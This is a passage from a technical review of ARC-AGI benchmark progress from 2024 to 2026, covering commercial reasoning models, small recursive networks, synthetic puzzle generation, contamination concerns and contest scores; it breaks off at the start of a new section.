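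At the high setting, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 tasks before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. Early answers were more often right, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed, so 82% would have overstated the model's ability.

### Harder puzzles

By the end of 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was no longer very useful for distinguishing between strong systems. A large ensemble of low-cost contest entries could reach 81% on the private tasks, not far below o3's more expensive run. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same grid format and pass@2 rule. It removed tasks that entries had solved in the 2020 contest from the evaluation sets and added new ones with larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle.

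Some of the new tasks target weaknesses that ARC Prize had observed in reasoning models. The models could usually find one rule that applied everywhere, but they had trouble when something in the grid determined which rule to use. Here is an invented puzzle of that kind, based on the falling puzzle:

```
          input        output

pair 1    1 0 6 0      1 0 0 0
          0 5 0 0      0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0      0 5 6 0

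pair 2    2 0 0 0      2 7 0 4
          0 7 0 0      0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 4      0 0 0 0

test      2 0 0 0      ?
          0 0 3 0
          0 8 0 0
```

A 1 in the corner means the other cells fall, and a 2 means they rise. The test input has a 2, so the 8 and the 3 move to the top row. A solver that has learned only "coloured cells fall" gets the test wrong, and so does one that moves the corner cell like the others.

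In one task, a solver has to stack shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outline. Another includes a key of small rectangles with holes, and each rectangle shows which colour to give shapes with the same number of holes. Reasoning models checked such symbols for symmetry and tried mirroring them, but did not treat them as standing for something else. Chollet and colleagues also describe puzzles in which the solver places objects one after another and each object's position depends on the previous one, so the solver cannot work out the final grid without going through every step.

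On the semi-private sets, the released o3 fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the ARChitects' 2024 system from 56% to 2.5%, and icecuber from 17% to 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so these results don't show which of the three systems was best at the harder puzzles.

### Testing the puzzles on people

Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for each task they solved. They solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted, including those from many puzzles that the designers later dropped, and the median time was just over two minutes. Success was not clearly related to occupation or to experience in programming, mathematics or puzzles. Chollet and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks don't depend on specialised knowledge.

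The designers matched the three 120-task evaluation sets so closely that average human accuracy on them differs by at most one percentage point. Reviewers also compared the tasks and treated two as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both.

ARC Prize lists a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 because at least two people solved every evaluation task. It also lists an average human score of 60%. The two-person standard is fairly easy to meet. Even if only one person in five can solve a puzzle, a group of ten will include at least two solvers about 62% of the time, so the test may include puzzles that most people can't solve. The average, though, probably understates what people could do with more patience. The study counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, and participants had an incentive to skip hard puzzles because they had limited time and earned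 $5 per solution.

With ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize also began to report a cost next to every score. It argues that a brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited resources, so a score means little unless readers know what resources were used to achieve it. The human cost is listed as $17 per task, including an attendance fee, although ARC Prize believes the real limit is closer to $2 to $5. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

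### Refinement loops

The first large gains on ARC-AGI-2 by commercial models came partly from software that other people built around them. A refinement loop makes a model propose a solution to one puzzle, checks the proposal and asks for a better one. On the original falling puzzle it might go like this:

1. The model proposes "move every coloured cell down two rows".
2. The software applies this to the demonstration inputs. Pair 1 comes out right, but in pair 2 the 5 leaves the grid.
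3. The software sends the error back, and the model proposes "move every coloured cell down to the bottom row".
4. The new rule reproduces all three demonstrations, so the software applies it to the test input.

In practice, these loops generate many proposals at a time and build on the better ones. Jeremy Berman's version writes its rules in English. Eric Pang's writes them in Python and collects useful pieces of code in a library that guides later attempts, as *ARC Prize 2025* describes. A computer can run Python exactly, but a model has to carry out English instructions and may make mistakes.

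Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The company reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. Without the loop, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, the highest verified score at the time for a commercial model on its own (ARC Prize, 2025).

Reasoning models already do some refinement on their own. Gemini 3 Pro and the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one ARC-AGI-1 task, using 96 and 138,000 tokens of reasoning respectively. The extra length was unnecessary there, but longer chains of thought leave room for second attempts. In one excerpt, Opus 4.5 detected that its solution broke one of the puzzle's constraints and searched for another arrangement. ARC Prize expected companies to build improvements like Poetiq's into their own models.

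### The models alone

Soon afterwards, models did as well without an external loop. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, and Gemini Deep Think later reached about 85%. Costs then fell faster than scores rose. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives verified results for a cheap Chinese model released on 31 July 2026. These results appear below with earlier ones on ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
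|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting (April 2025) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop (late 2025) | 54% | $31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum setting (July 2026) | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| Average person in ARC Prize's tests | 60% | $17 |

The DeepSeek model scored higher than Poetiq's system at less than 1/700 of the cost. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 89.0% at two cents per task, compared with 87.5% at $4,560 for o3 nineteen months earlier.

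Longer reasoning helped the DeepSeek model much more on ARC-AGI-2 than on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, its score rose from 46.0% to 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 84.0% to 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1. However, it solved a few public tasks at the middle setting and failed them at the highest, which suggests that some results still depend on chance.

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize judged that reaching the contest's 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it cheaply still required new scientific ideas. Cheap solutions existed a year later. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the private tasks with programs that run offline, and that the best scored 91.25%. Frieder, one of the entrants, attributes results at this level to many complementary design and training choices rather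 than to any single component. If Frieder is right, engineering also closed much of the cost gap.

### How these systems differ from those that use altered copies

Unlike the ARChitects' 2024 system, a commercial reasoning model keeps its weights fixed during the test. It adapts to a puzzle by writing text in which it can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and revise it. Mitchell thought o3 used no altered copies of puzzles in training or during the test, but she was not certain. Companies rarely describe their training data in enough detail to rule out augmentation during training.

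Checking a rule against the demonstrations can catch a mistake that the model makes in every orientation, which voting across orientations would miss. But it can't catch a wrong rule that fits all the demonstrations.

The reliability of this check depends on what performs it. A refinement loop that runs Python compares the output with the correct grid cell by cell. Within a chain of thought, the model has to make the comparison itself, and Chollet warned that such judgements might fail on unfamiliar material. He had expected progress to come from programs that a computer could execute, and he considered their absence an important difference between o3 and the kind of program search he had recommended.

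Mitchell had been disappointed by the 2024 contest methods because they relied on extensive practice with ARC puzzles, extra examples made from each puzzle's demonstrations, and a lot of computation. ARC interested her because a solver was supposed to need none of these. The expensive o3 run still used a lot of computation, but the cheap models of 2026 largely removed that objection. She also asked whether o3's correct answers came from the intended abstractions, which later experiments tested directly. As more ARC material entered training data, it became harder to check whether a model had solved the puzzles with little or no practice on ARC itself.

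### Colour names that were not in the prompt

ARC Prize tests language models by sending them the grids as lists of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's display uses these colours for 3 and 6. The assignment is arbitrary, so the model could not have worked it out from the puzzle. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model's training.

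This is good evidence that the model had learned about ARC, but not that it had seen the hidden tasks. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with programs and discussions that use the same colours, and the model could have learned the colour code from any of these. The excerpt also doesn't show that this knowledge changed an answer, since a model that recognises the format might still have to work out the rule from the demonstrations.

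ARC Prize nevertheless believes that familiarity with ARC is helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* introduces the term "knowledge-dependent overfitting" for this effect. In ordinary overfitting, a system learns details of particular puzzles and does worse on new ones, as icecuber did. Here, a model learns what ARC puzzles are generally like, which also helps on the hidden puzzles because they resemble the public ones. For example, a model trained on many puzzles about moving cells might quickly try "falls until it hits something" on a new one. Its public and hidden scores could then be equally high, so comparing them would not reveal this kind of overfitting.

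ARC-AGI-2's three evaluation sets were matched to each other, which may have made this easier, because public puzzles are better practice when they closely resemble the hidden ones. Keeping the private tasks offline prevents leaks, but they are still the same kind of puzzle as the public tasks.

Whether this is a flaw depends partly on what the score is supposed to measure. ARC Prize accepts that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from anything they have seen, and calls this real progress. But it claims they do so only in areas where their training provides enough background knowledge, a limit it says human reasoning doesn't have. As evidence for the models' limit, it cites successes in mathematics, programming contests and ARC, all well-documented fields where answers can be checked. These examples fit the claim but don't test it, which would require comparing the same model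 on familiar and unfamiliar material of equal difficulty. The claim about human reasoning is also questionable, because people bring years of experience with objects, pictures and puzzles to an ARC task.

ARC Prize could not tell whether companies had deliberately trained on ARC material, or how many points familiarity with it had added to their models' scores. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with ARC material and one without, which is essentially the comparison Marcus had asked for with o3. Outsiders could more easily replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, as researchers did in 2023. That would measure how much a model depends on the usual digits, but the rules would be as familiar as before.

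## Small networks trained from scratch, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can avoid guessing what a commercial model has already seen by training a network from scratch on known puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network, HRM, which has 27 million weights and was never trained on text. It scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies the design. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights and scored 44.6% and 7.8% on the same two sets of tasks. The paper won first place in the 2025 contest's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

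Both papers compare these scores with those of much larger language models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But the language models' scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses the harder semi-private tasks. HRM later scored 32% on those tasks, slightly below o3-mini.

### A label for each puzzle

Most language-model solvers receive a puzzle's demonstration pairs together with its test input. HRM and TRM are instead trained on single input-output pairs, each with a label that identifies the puzzle. The label is a list of numbers (an embedding) that the network learns along with its weights. At test time the network receives only the test input and the label, so any information about the puzzle's rule has to be stored in the label or the weights.

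The network can learn a label for an evaluation puzzle because its training data includes that puzzle's demonstration pairs. The answers to the test inputs stay hidden. Each puzzle also has about 1,000 altered copies, and each copy gets its own label. For the falling puzzle, part of the data might look like this:

```
                          input      output

training   label 17       0 3 0      0 0 0
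           (unaltered)    0 0 0      0 0 0
                          0 0 0      0 3 0

training   label 18       0 0 0      0 0 0
           (quarter       0 0 3      3 0 0
           turn)          0 0 0      0 0 0

test       label 17       0 0 6      ?
                          0 7 0
                          8 0 0
```

The network has to learn to associate label 17 with "fall down" and label 18 with "slide left". To answer, the system solves the test input in all 1,000 versions, converts the answers back to the original form and submits the two most common grids.

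The usual parameter counts leave out the labels. TRM trains on 960 puzzles, with 1,000 copies of each and 512 numbers per label, so its label table could hold about 490 million numbers. Vakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* puts the total at more than 300 million and argues that this makes TRM partly a lookup table. TRM uses only one label at a time, so 7 million is a fair measure of the network that does the computing, but it excludes the labels, which training also has to fit.

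### Refining an answer

Wang and colleagues modelled HRM's two modules, a fast one for details and a slow one for planning, on brain regions that work at different speeds. The modules update each other several times and then produce a grid. An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, starting each round where the last one stopped. During training, the system compares the grid with the correct output after every round and adjusts the weights, a technique called deep supervision.

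TRM replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, and updates them from the input *x*:

1. *z* ← net(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times
2. *y* ← net(*y*, *z*), once

One round runs these steps three times, which takes 21 passes through the network. Sixteen rounds take 336 passes, equivalent to a network 672 layers deep. On Sudoku, where Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the design choices, four layers with fewer repetitions scored 79.5%, compared with 87.4% for two layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when there is so little data, but has no theory to explain it.

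### Taking HRM apart

HRM attracted a lot of attention online, and ARC Prize set out to find which parts of it mattered. The results, based mainly on four experiments, appeared in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a plain transformer, the standard type of network in language models, and kept the rest of the system. A transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, and the two were level with only one round of the outer loop. Wang and colleagues had reported a much larger gap, 21.0% for a transformer against 40.3% for HRM, but they had changed the architecture and added adaptive refinement at the same time.

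A second round of the outer loop raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Repeated correction during training apparently teaches the network to give a better first answer.

The score was close to its maximum with 300 augmented copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000, and within 4% of the maximum with 30. The number of copies used in training affected the score more than the number of votes at the end.

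HRM's training data contained 400 public training puzzles, 160 ConceptARC puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs alone, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially test-time training without pretraining.

In the last experiment, the model trained on all 400 evaluation puzzles together, so what it learned from one could still help it solve another. ARC Prize did not have time to train on each puzzle separately, and guessed that this would give about 21%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, ran that experiment with TRM, whose best score was 19.63%. TRM reached 37.50% when they first trained it on the 400 public training puzzles and then on each evaluation puzzle separately, so training on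 other puzzles helped it a great deal. If HRM behaves similarly, much of its 31% came from learning across the evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize was too quick to conclude that such learning has limited value.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also tested the number of versions of each puzzle separately from the amount of training. For example, if a network is trained on 15,300 examples from a puzzle with three pairs, each altered pair appears 100 times with 51 versions of the puzzle, but only about five times with 1,001 versions. With the same amount of training, more versions helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons, but typically by less than a point. Twenty times as much training helped in every comparison, typically by about 5 points, but increased the time needed to test TRM on 400 puzzles from 10–14 hours on an A100 processor to about 150. They ran each setting only once, so small differences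 may be due to chance.

### Labels, votes and steps in TRM

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied the version of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify the model's score. With one guess allowed per puzzle, the model scored 29.25% when it answered each puzzle once, and 40.00% when the guess was chosen by a vote among its answers to 1,000 augmented copies of the puzzle.

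When Roye-Azar and colleagues then gave the network wrong labels, its score fell to zero, both with random labels and with one fixed label that belonged to no evaluation puzzle. They suggest that a label works like a key that retrieves a stored program for its puzzle. Without the demonstration pairs, only the label identifies the rule to use, and a wrong label selects another rule. The zero therefore doesn't show that TRM memorised test answers, which were never in its training data.

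The score of Vakde's small transformer for ARC dropped from about 44% to 24% without puzzle labels. It may still solve some puzzles without them because a test input often resembles its puzzle's demonstration inputs, so a network trained on those can partly recognise the puzzle from the grid alone.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also scored TRM's answers after each refinement step. With the vote included, TRM scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, and two more steps made no difference. TRM thus reached most of its final accuracy on ARC in one step. Wang and colleagues had likewise found that extra computation at test time helped HRM with Sudoku but hardly at all with ARC, and they attributed this to ARC solutions needing only a few transformations.

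### What limits these networks

In 2026, Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared the designs more systematically, testing a shared module against separate fast and slow modules with the same total number of weights. Neither design was better on all their tasks, but the shared module did better on ARC-AGI-1. Doubling the number of layers did not consistently improve results. Their own network, which has 13.6 million weights and limits how much each step can change its internal state, scored 59.5% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

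A control network without repeated steps scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2. Over half of the best ARC-AGI-1 score was therefore possible without recursion. On Sudoku, the control scored 18.3%, against 98.41% with recursion, so recursive designs have a larger advantage there than on ARC. The paper's ARC-AGI-1 scores for HRM and TRM match the original papers to the decimal, which suggests that they were copied rather than measured again.

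Repeated steps can also do harm. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, ran TRM for longer than usual on Sudoku. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and then fell to 58.1%, because later steps overwrote correct cells. TRM passes each new state on in full. Their network, InfiLoop, learns how much of it to accept:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + γₜ (*z*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)

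Here *h* is the state the network carries forward, *z* is the newly computed state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, the network keeps *h* nearly unchanged. InfiLoop has 7 million weights and scored 49.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. However, the tests that showed correct answers being undone used only Sudoku.

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, give a condition for when a step is useful. They compare the probability of each possible colour for a cell before and after the step:

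*A*(colour) = log P(colour after the step) − log P(colour before the step)

Relying more on the step improves the prediction if *A* for the correct colour is higher than the average of *A* over all colours, weighted by their current probabilities. To encourage such steps, training uses intermediate targets, which are versions of the correct grid that are less damaged at each step. This cut the number of passes by a factor of 18 without lowering performance. With the same method, a network of 0.8 million weights scored 24% on ARC-AGI-1.

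Scores on ARC-AGI-2 remain low and hard to reproduce. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports 16.0% with one guess for a related network, but Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 5.83% when they retrained it. Li, Muhtar and colleagues measured 4.6% for a released version of TRM, compared with the original 7.8%, a difference of only about four of the 120 tasks. InfiLoop's 13.6% exceeds TRM's 7.8% by a wider margin, so better designs probably help. Training recurrent networks on synthetic puzzles matched to the test also raises their scores.

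### Three other designs

CompressARC, introduced in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), learns from even less data. For each puzzle, it trains a new, randomly initialized network of 76,000 weights on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training tasks. According to ARC Prize, each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

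CompressARC looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. A list of all the cells in the falling puzzle is long, whereas "the same cells, moved to the bottom" is short, and it also fills in the answer. The network starts from random noise *z* and turns it into a full set of grids. Training minimises approximately

*L* = (information stored in *z*) + (information needed to correct the known grids).

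The unknown answer grid adds nothing to the second term, so the network can fill it with whatever follows from the shortest description it finds. Searching for the shortest possible description would take far too long, so Liao and Gu approximate the search with ordinary network training.

CompressARC uses no altered copies. Its network *N* instead has the symmetries built in, so that for any rotation, reflection, recolouring or reordering *t*,

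*N*(*t*(*z*)) = *t*(*N*(*z*)).

HRM has to learn from examples that rotated puzzles work alike, and may learn this imperfectly, whereas CompressARC's design guarantees it. By default the network treats all four directions alike, so for the falling puzzle it has to record in *z* that things fall down and not sideways. It also has operations designed for grids, such as one that shifts a pattern by one cell. These choices limit what it can do; for example, it can continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea more narrowly, building only the interchangeability of symbols into a recurrent network of 2 million weights.

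VARC, the system in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, uses assumptions from image recognition. It enlarges each grid by a random whole number, places it at random on a 64×64 canvas and divides the canvas into patches of 2×2 cells. The network has 18 million weights and uses two-dimensional positions, so it doesn't have to learn which cells are vertical neighbours. It first trains on about 400,000 pairs, most of them generated by Hodel's RE-ARC programs. For each test puzzle, it then learns a new label and updates its weights, which takes about 70 seconds. It scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several VARC models scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person.

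VARC gives rotated and recoloured copies their own labels, but shifted and enlarged copies share one label. This assumes that shifts and enlargements leave the rule unchanged. That assumption can fail for rules that relate counts to lengths, as the doubling example in the first section showed.

Vakde wanted to see how far an ordinary transformer could get with little data and money. The first version scored 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $2. The second, described in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It took an hour and a half to train on one consumer graphics card, and the 67 cents covered both training and answering. ARC Prize's run of HRM cost $148.50 for 100 tasks. TRM trained for about three days on four H100 processors, which was far more computation than the 2025 contest allowed, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*.

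Vakde's network has no recursion. It gives all copies of a puzzle the same label, training it to store what they have in common. Each cell has a position in three dimensions, with the input grid in one layer and the output grid directly above it. When Vakde replaced these three-dimensional positions with positions along a single line, the score fell to 24%.

### The dispute over hand-supplied symmetries

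HRM, TRM and CompressARC all benefit from their designers' knowledge of ARC. HRM and TRM get it from altered copies of the puzzles, while CompressARC has it built into its architecture. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts such priors against a system, but ARC scores are not adjusted for them.

Vakde considers specially built architectures allowed but "against the spirit of the benchmark". The objection draws on computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the view that general methods using more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge. If designers build the equivalence of rotated puzzles into a network, the network hasn't learned it, and the same technique may not help with other problems. Vakde also criticizes altered copies of puzzles for this reason and regrets having used them.

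*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* argues that people solve ARC puzzles partly by analogy with experience, especially visual experience. They have watched things fall and looked in mirrors long before they see a puzzle about gravity or reflection. A network trained only on ARC has had no such experience, so giving it some visual assumptions makes the comparison with people fairer.

ARC's own rules partly support this reply. The test assumes that every solver knows about rotation and symmetry, and it matches colours to digits arbitrarily, so telling a network that colours are interchangeable gives it little information about any particular puzzle. But a designer can choose a network's assumptions to suit ARC, whereas a person's experience was not selected for the test. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to improve CompressARC's architecture, which they call heavily engineered. So although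 CompressARC has no pretraining, some knowledge from other puzzles reached it through its designers.

The designers' contribution is hard to measure. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on single puzzles, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. CompressARC solved 20%, but it differs from the U-Net in its training objective and special operations as well as its symmetries. Learning from one puzzle also doesn't require built-in symmetries. In Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's experiments, VARC reached 35.50% when trained from scratch on altered copies of each puzzle separately.

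Vakde's own results show how difficult it is to keep the designer's knowledge out of the network, since 20 points depended on using three-dimensional positions. These positions also encode knowledge about ARC, namely that grids have rows and columns and that a cell in the input corresponds to the cell in the same place in the output.

### The dispute over training on evaluation pairs

Critics of Vakde's first model called its method "training on test". Vakde replied that this term means training on the test answers, which stayed hidden. ARC Prize made the same point about HRM.

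A better objection is that these systems train on all the evaluation puzzles at once. A person taking the test doesn't study the demonstrations of all 400 puzzles before answering the first. Joint training lets a system learn which ideas are common in the test and use one puzzle's pairs to help solve another. Vakde accepts that the objection is partly valid and responded by also reporting a score for training on one puzzle at a time. The table shows how scores on ARC-AGI-1 vary with what a system trains on.

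| System | Only the puzzle it answers | Public training puzzles, then the puzzle it answers | All puzzles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | | |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% (54.5% with RE-ARC) | |
| Vakde's transformer | 20% | | 44% |

TRM and Vakde's transformer each lose more than half their score when trained on one puzzle at a time. TRM recovers most of the loss if it first trains on the public training puzzles, which ARC provides for that purpose. The remaining 7 points are a rough upper estimate of what TRM gains from seeing the other evaluation puzzles, because the joint run also included ConceptARC and the two runs used different training schedules.

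Joint training also makes a system less useful outside a fixed test. HRM can't answer a new puzzle until someone trains the network on that puzzle's pairs. VARC can learn a label for an unfamiliar puzzle in about a minute, without retraining from scratch.

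## Synthetic puzzles and coding agents in the ARC Prize contests, 2024 to 2026

VARC's score rose from 40.0% to 54.5% when its training included RE-ARC, a kind of data that rotation and recolouring can't supply. An altered copy keeps the arrangement of the original grids. Michael Hodel's RE-ARC programs draw new grids for a known rule, and other programs invent new rules. Here is pair 1 of the falling puzzle with the three kinds of practice material that a developer could make from it:

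```
                     input        output

original pair        0 3 0        0 0 0
                     0 0 0        0 0 0
                     0 0 0        0 3 0

altered copy         0 0 0        0 0 0
                     0 0 7        7 0 0
                     0 0 0        0 0 0

new example of       0 4 0 0      0 0 0 0
the same rule        0 0 0 9      0 4 0 0
                     0 6 0 0      0 6 0 9

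new rule: cells      0 3 0        0 3 0
leave a trail to     0 0 5        0 3 5
the bottom row       0 0 0        0 3 5
```

In the new example, two cells in one column pile up, which no altered copy of the original puzzle could show. Whoever writes the program has to decide that the cells pile up, so the method only works for puzzles whose rule somebody already knows. Hodel wrote a generator by hand for each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. He also wrote a verifier for each puzzle, a separate program that must turn every generated input into the matching output.

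### Puzzles written by a language model

RE-ARC adds no new rules. To get new rules, Li and colleagues asked a language model to write programs modelled on a set of seed programs. Each program contains a rule and code for making suitable inputs, so running it produces a complete puzzle. They made their 400,000 training puzzles this way.

They trained two models of the same design on these puzzles, one to predict output grids (transduction) and one to write programs (induction). The two models solved different test puzzles despite being trained on the same ones, so combining them was worthwhile. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual patterns that are hard to define precisely. For example, a program can count 17 cells without error, but it is harder to write one that recognises which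 cells are "noise".

A model that writes programs can also generate its own training data. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, trains a language model on records of its own searches for programs. According to ARC Prize, SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and took second place in the 2025 paper awards.

Running a generated program shows that it works, but not that it makes a good puzzle. Two programs may implement the same rule in different ways, or the demonstrations may fit several rules, as pair 1 of the falling puzzle does. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, by Nguyen Minh Thang and Trinh Thi Phuong, found no report of checks for either problem in the descriptions of Li and colleagues' puzzles or of the puzzles behind NVARC, the 2025 winner.

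They built a collection of 12,000 rules with both checks. To detect duplicates, they ran each candidate rule on a fixed set of grids and compared the results with those of the rules already accepted. No two of their 89,600 candidates had the same program text, but 29,423 behaved like an earlier rule once they accounted for rotations and reflections. To ensure that the demonstrations identified the rule, they selected up to eight similar rules for each puzzle and required each to fail on at least two of the puzzle's six pairs. They also rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve, such as copying a demonstration output. They produced 95,993 puzzles without using a language model.

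### Practice on matching puzzles

Whether generated puzzles help depends on how closely they resemble the test. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) extended Hodel's method to ARC-AGI-2. They had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a generator for each of the benchmark's 1,000 public training puzzles. They checked the results with automatic tests, by eye, and with a model from a different family. People reviewed and corrected the cases that model flagged. The collection is called Re-ARC2.

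With it they trained a small recurrent network similar to TRM. The table shows its pass@2 scores on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

| Generated training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.61% |
| RE-ARC (400 rules from ARC-AGI-1) | 28.47% |
| Re-ARC2, smaller quantity | 35.97% |
| Re-ARC2, larger quantity | 37.22% |

The first and last scores are averages of four runs, and the other two appear to be single runs. The last score varied by only about 2 points between runs, so its 9-point advantage over RE-ARC is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller amount of Re-ARC2 data also beat RE-ARC by 7.5 points, so the number of examples per rule is not the main reason for the advantage.

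Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to matching the generators to the test. But Re-ARC2 also covers two and a half times as many rules. Most of these rules aren't new to the ARC series, since 767 of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles come from the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The gain could come from practising more rules, practising the 233 newer ones, or both. Training on 400 randomly chosen Re-ARC2 generators would help separate these explanations.

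With longer training, the network reached 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1. These are by far the highest scores among the networks trained from scratch in the previous section, but they come from public puzzles. RE-ARC raised a comparable version's ARC-AGI-1 score from 62.7% to 80.7%, a larger gain than most design changes to such networks have produced.

### How NVARC worked

NVARC won the 2025 contest by combining generated puzzles with the ARChitects' methods from 2024. NVIDIA names two of its researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, as the winners. Thang and Phuong describe how the version the team released works.

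1. **Generating puzzles.** A language model writes puzzles and the code that produces their grids, and the team runs the code. With RE-ARC and two smaller collections added, this gives 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic.
2. **Training.** Altered copies turn these into 3.26 million training samples, or about 31 per puzzle. The model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and its vocabulary has only 16 tokens, including the ten colours.
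3. **Test-time training.** For each test puzzle, the system trains a fresh adapter on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations. These combine the eight rotations and reflections with 16 colour permutations.
4. **Searching.** It shows the model the test input in 16 views. In each view, a depth-first search keeps every partial grid with a probability of at least 20%, so it can return no more than five complete grids.
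5. **Choosing.** It converts the candidates back to the original form, scores each one in eight new views and submits the best two.

The scoring rule in step 5 differs from the ARChitects' product of probabilities:

score(*s*) = (number of times the search found *s*) − (average of −log P(*s*) over the eight new views).

Suppose the search finds candidate A ten times and candidate B three times. If A's geometric-mean probability is 61%, the second term is 0.5 and A's score is 9.5. If B's is 82%, the second term is 0.2 and B's score is 2.8. The count usually decides the result, so the rule works much like a vote. The probabilities break near-ties and substantially lower the scores only of grids that are very unlikely under the new views.

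Every step after the first thus involves altered copies. Thang and Phuong also ran the model without test-time training or the search, and had a larger model choose between its sampled answers. This version scored 10.42%, while the full system averaged 28.96%. The two versions chose their answers differently, so the 18.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of augmentation alone, but the initial practice clearly wasn't enough to produce NVARC's score.

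### One system, two scores

NVARC's 2025 result appears as both 27.64% and 24.03%, probably because the two scores come from different hidden puzzles. A contest entry runs on 240 puzzles, 120 semi-private and 120 private. During the contest, entrants see only the semi-private score, which appears on the public leaderboard. The private score decides the winners. ARC Prize lists 24.03% as the private score. The 27.64% is probably the semi-private score, since four later runs of the released model scored between 28.47% and 29.86% on that set. NVIDIA announced 24.03% as a public-leaderboard score, probably by mistake.

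The difference of 3.6 points is about four puzzles. Chance could easily account for it, because repeated runs of the same system on the same puzzles typically vary by about 2 points. Selection also tends to create such a gap, because an entrant who submits many versions and keeps the one with the best semi-private score will tend to pick a lucky run, and the luck doesn't carry over to the private puzzles.

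The winning system cost about $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

### When more puzzles did not help

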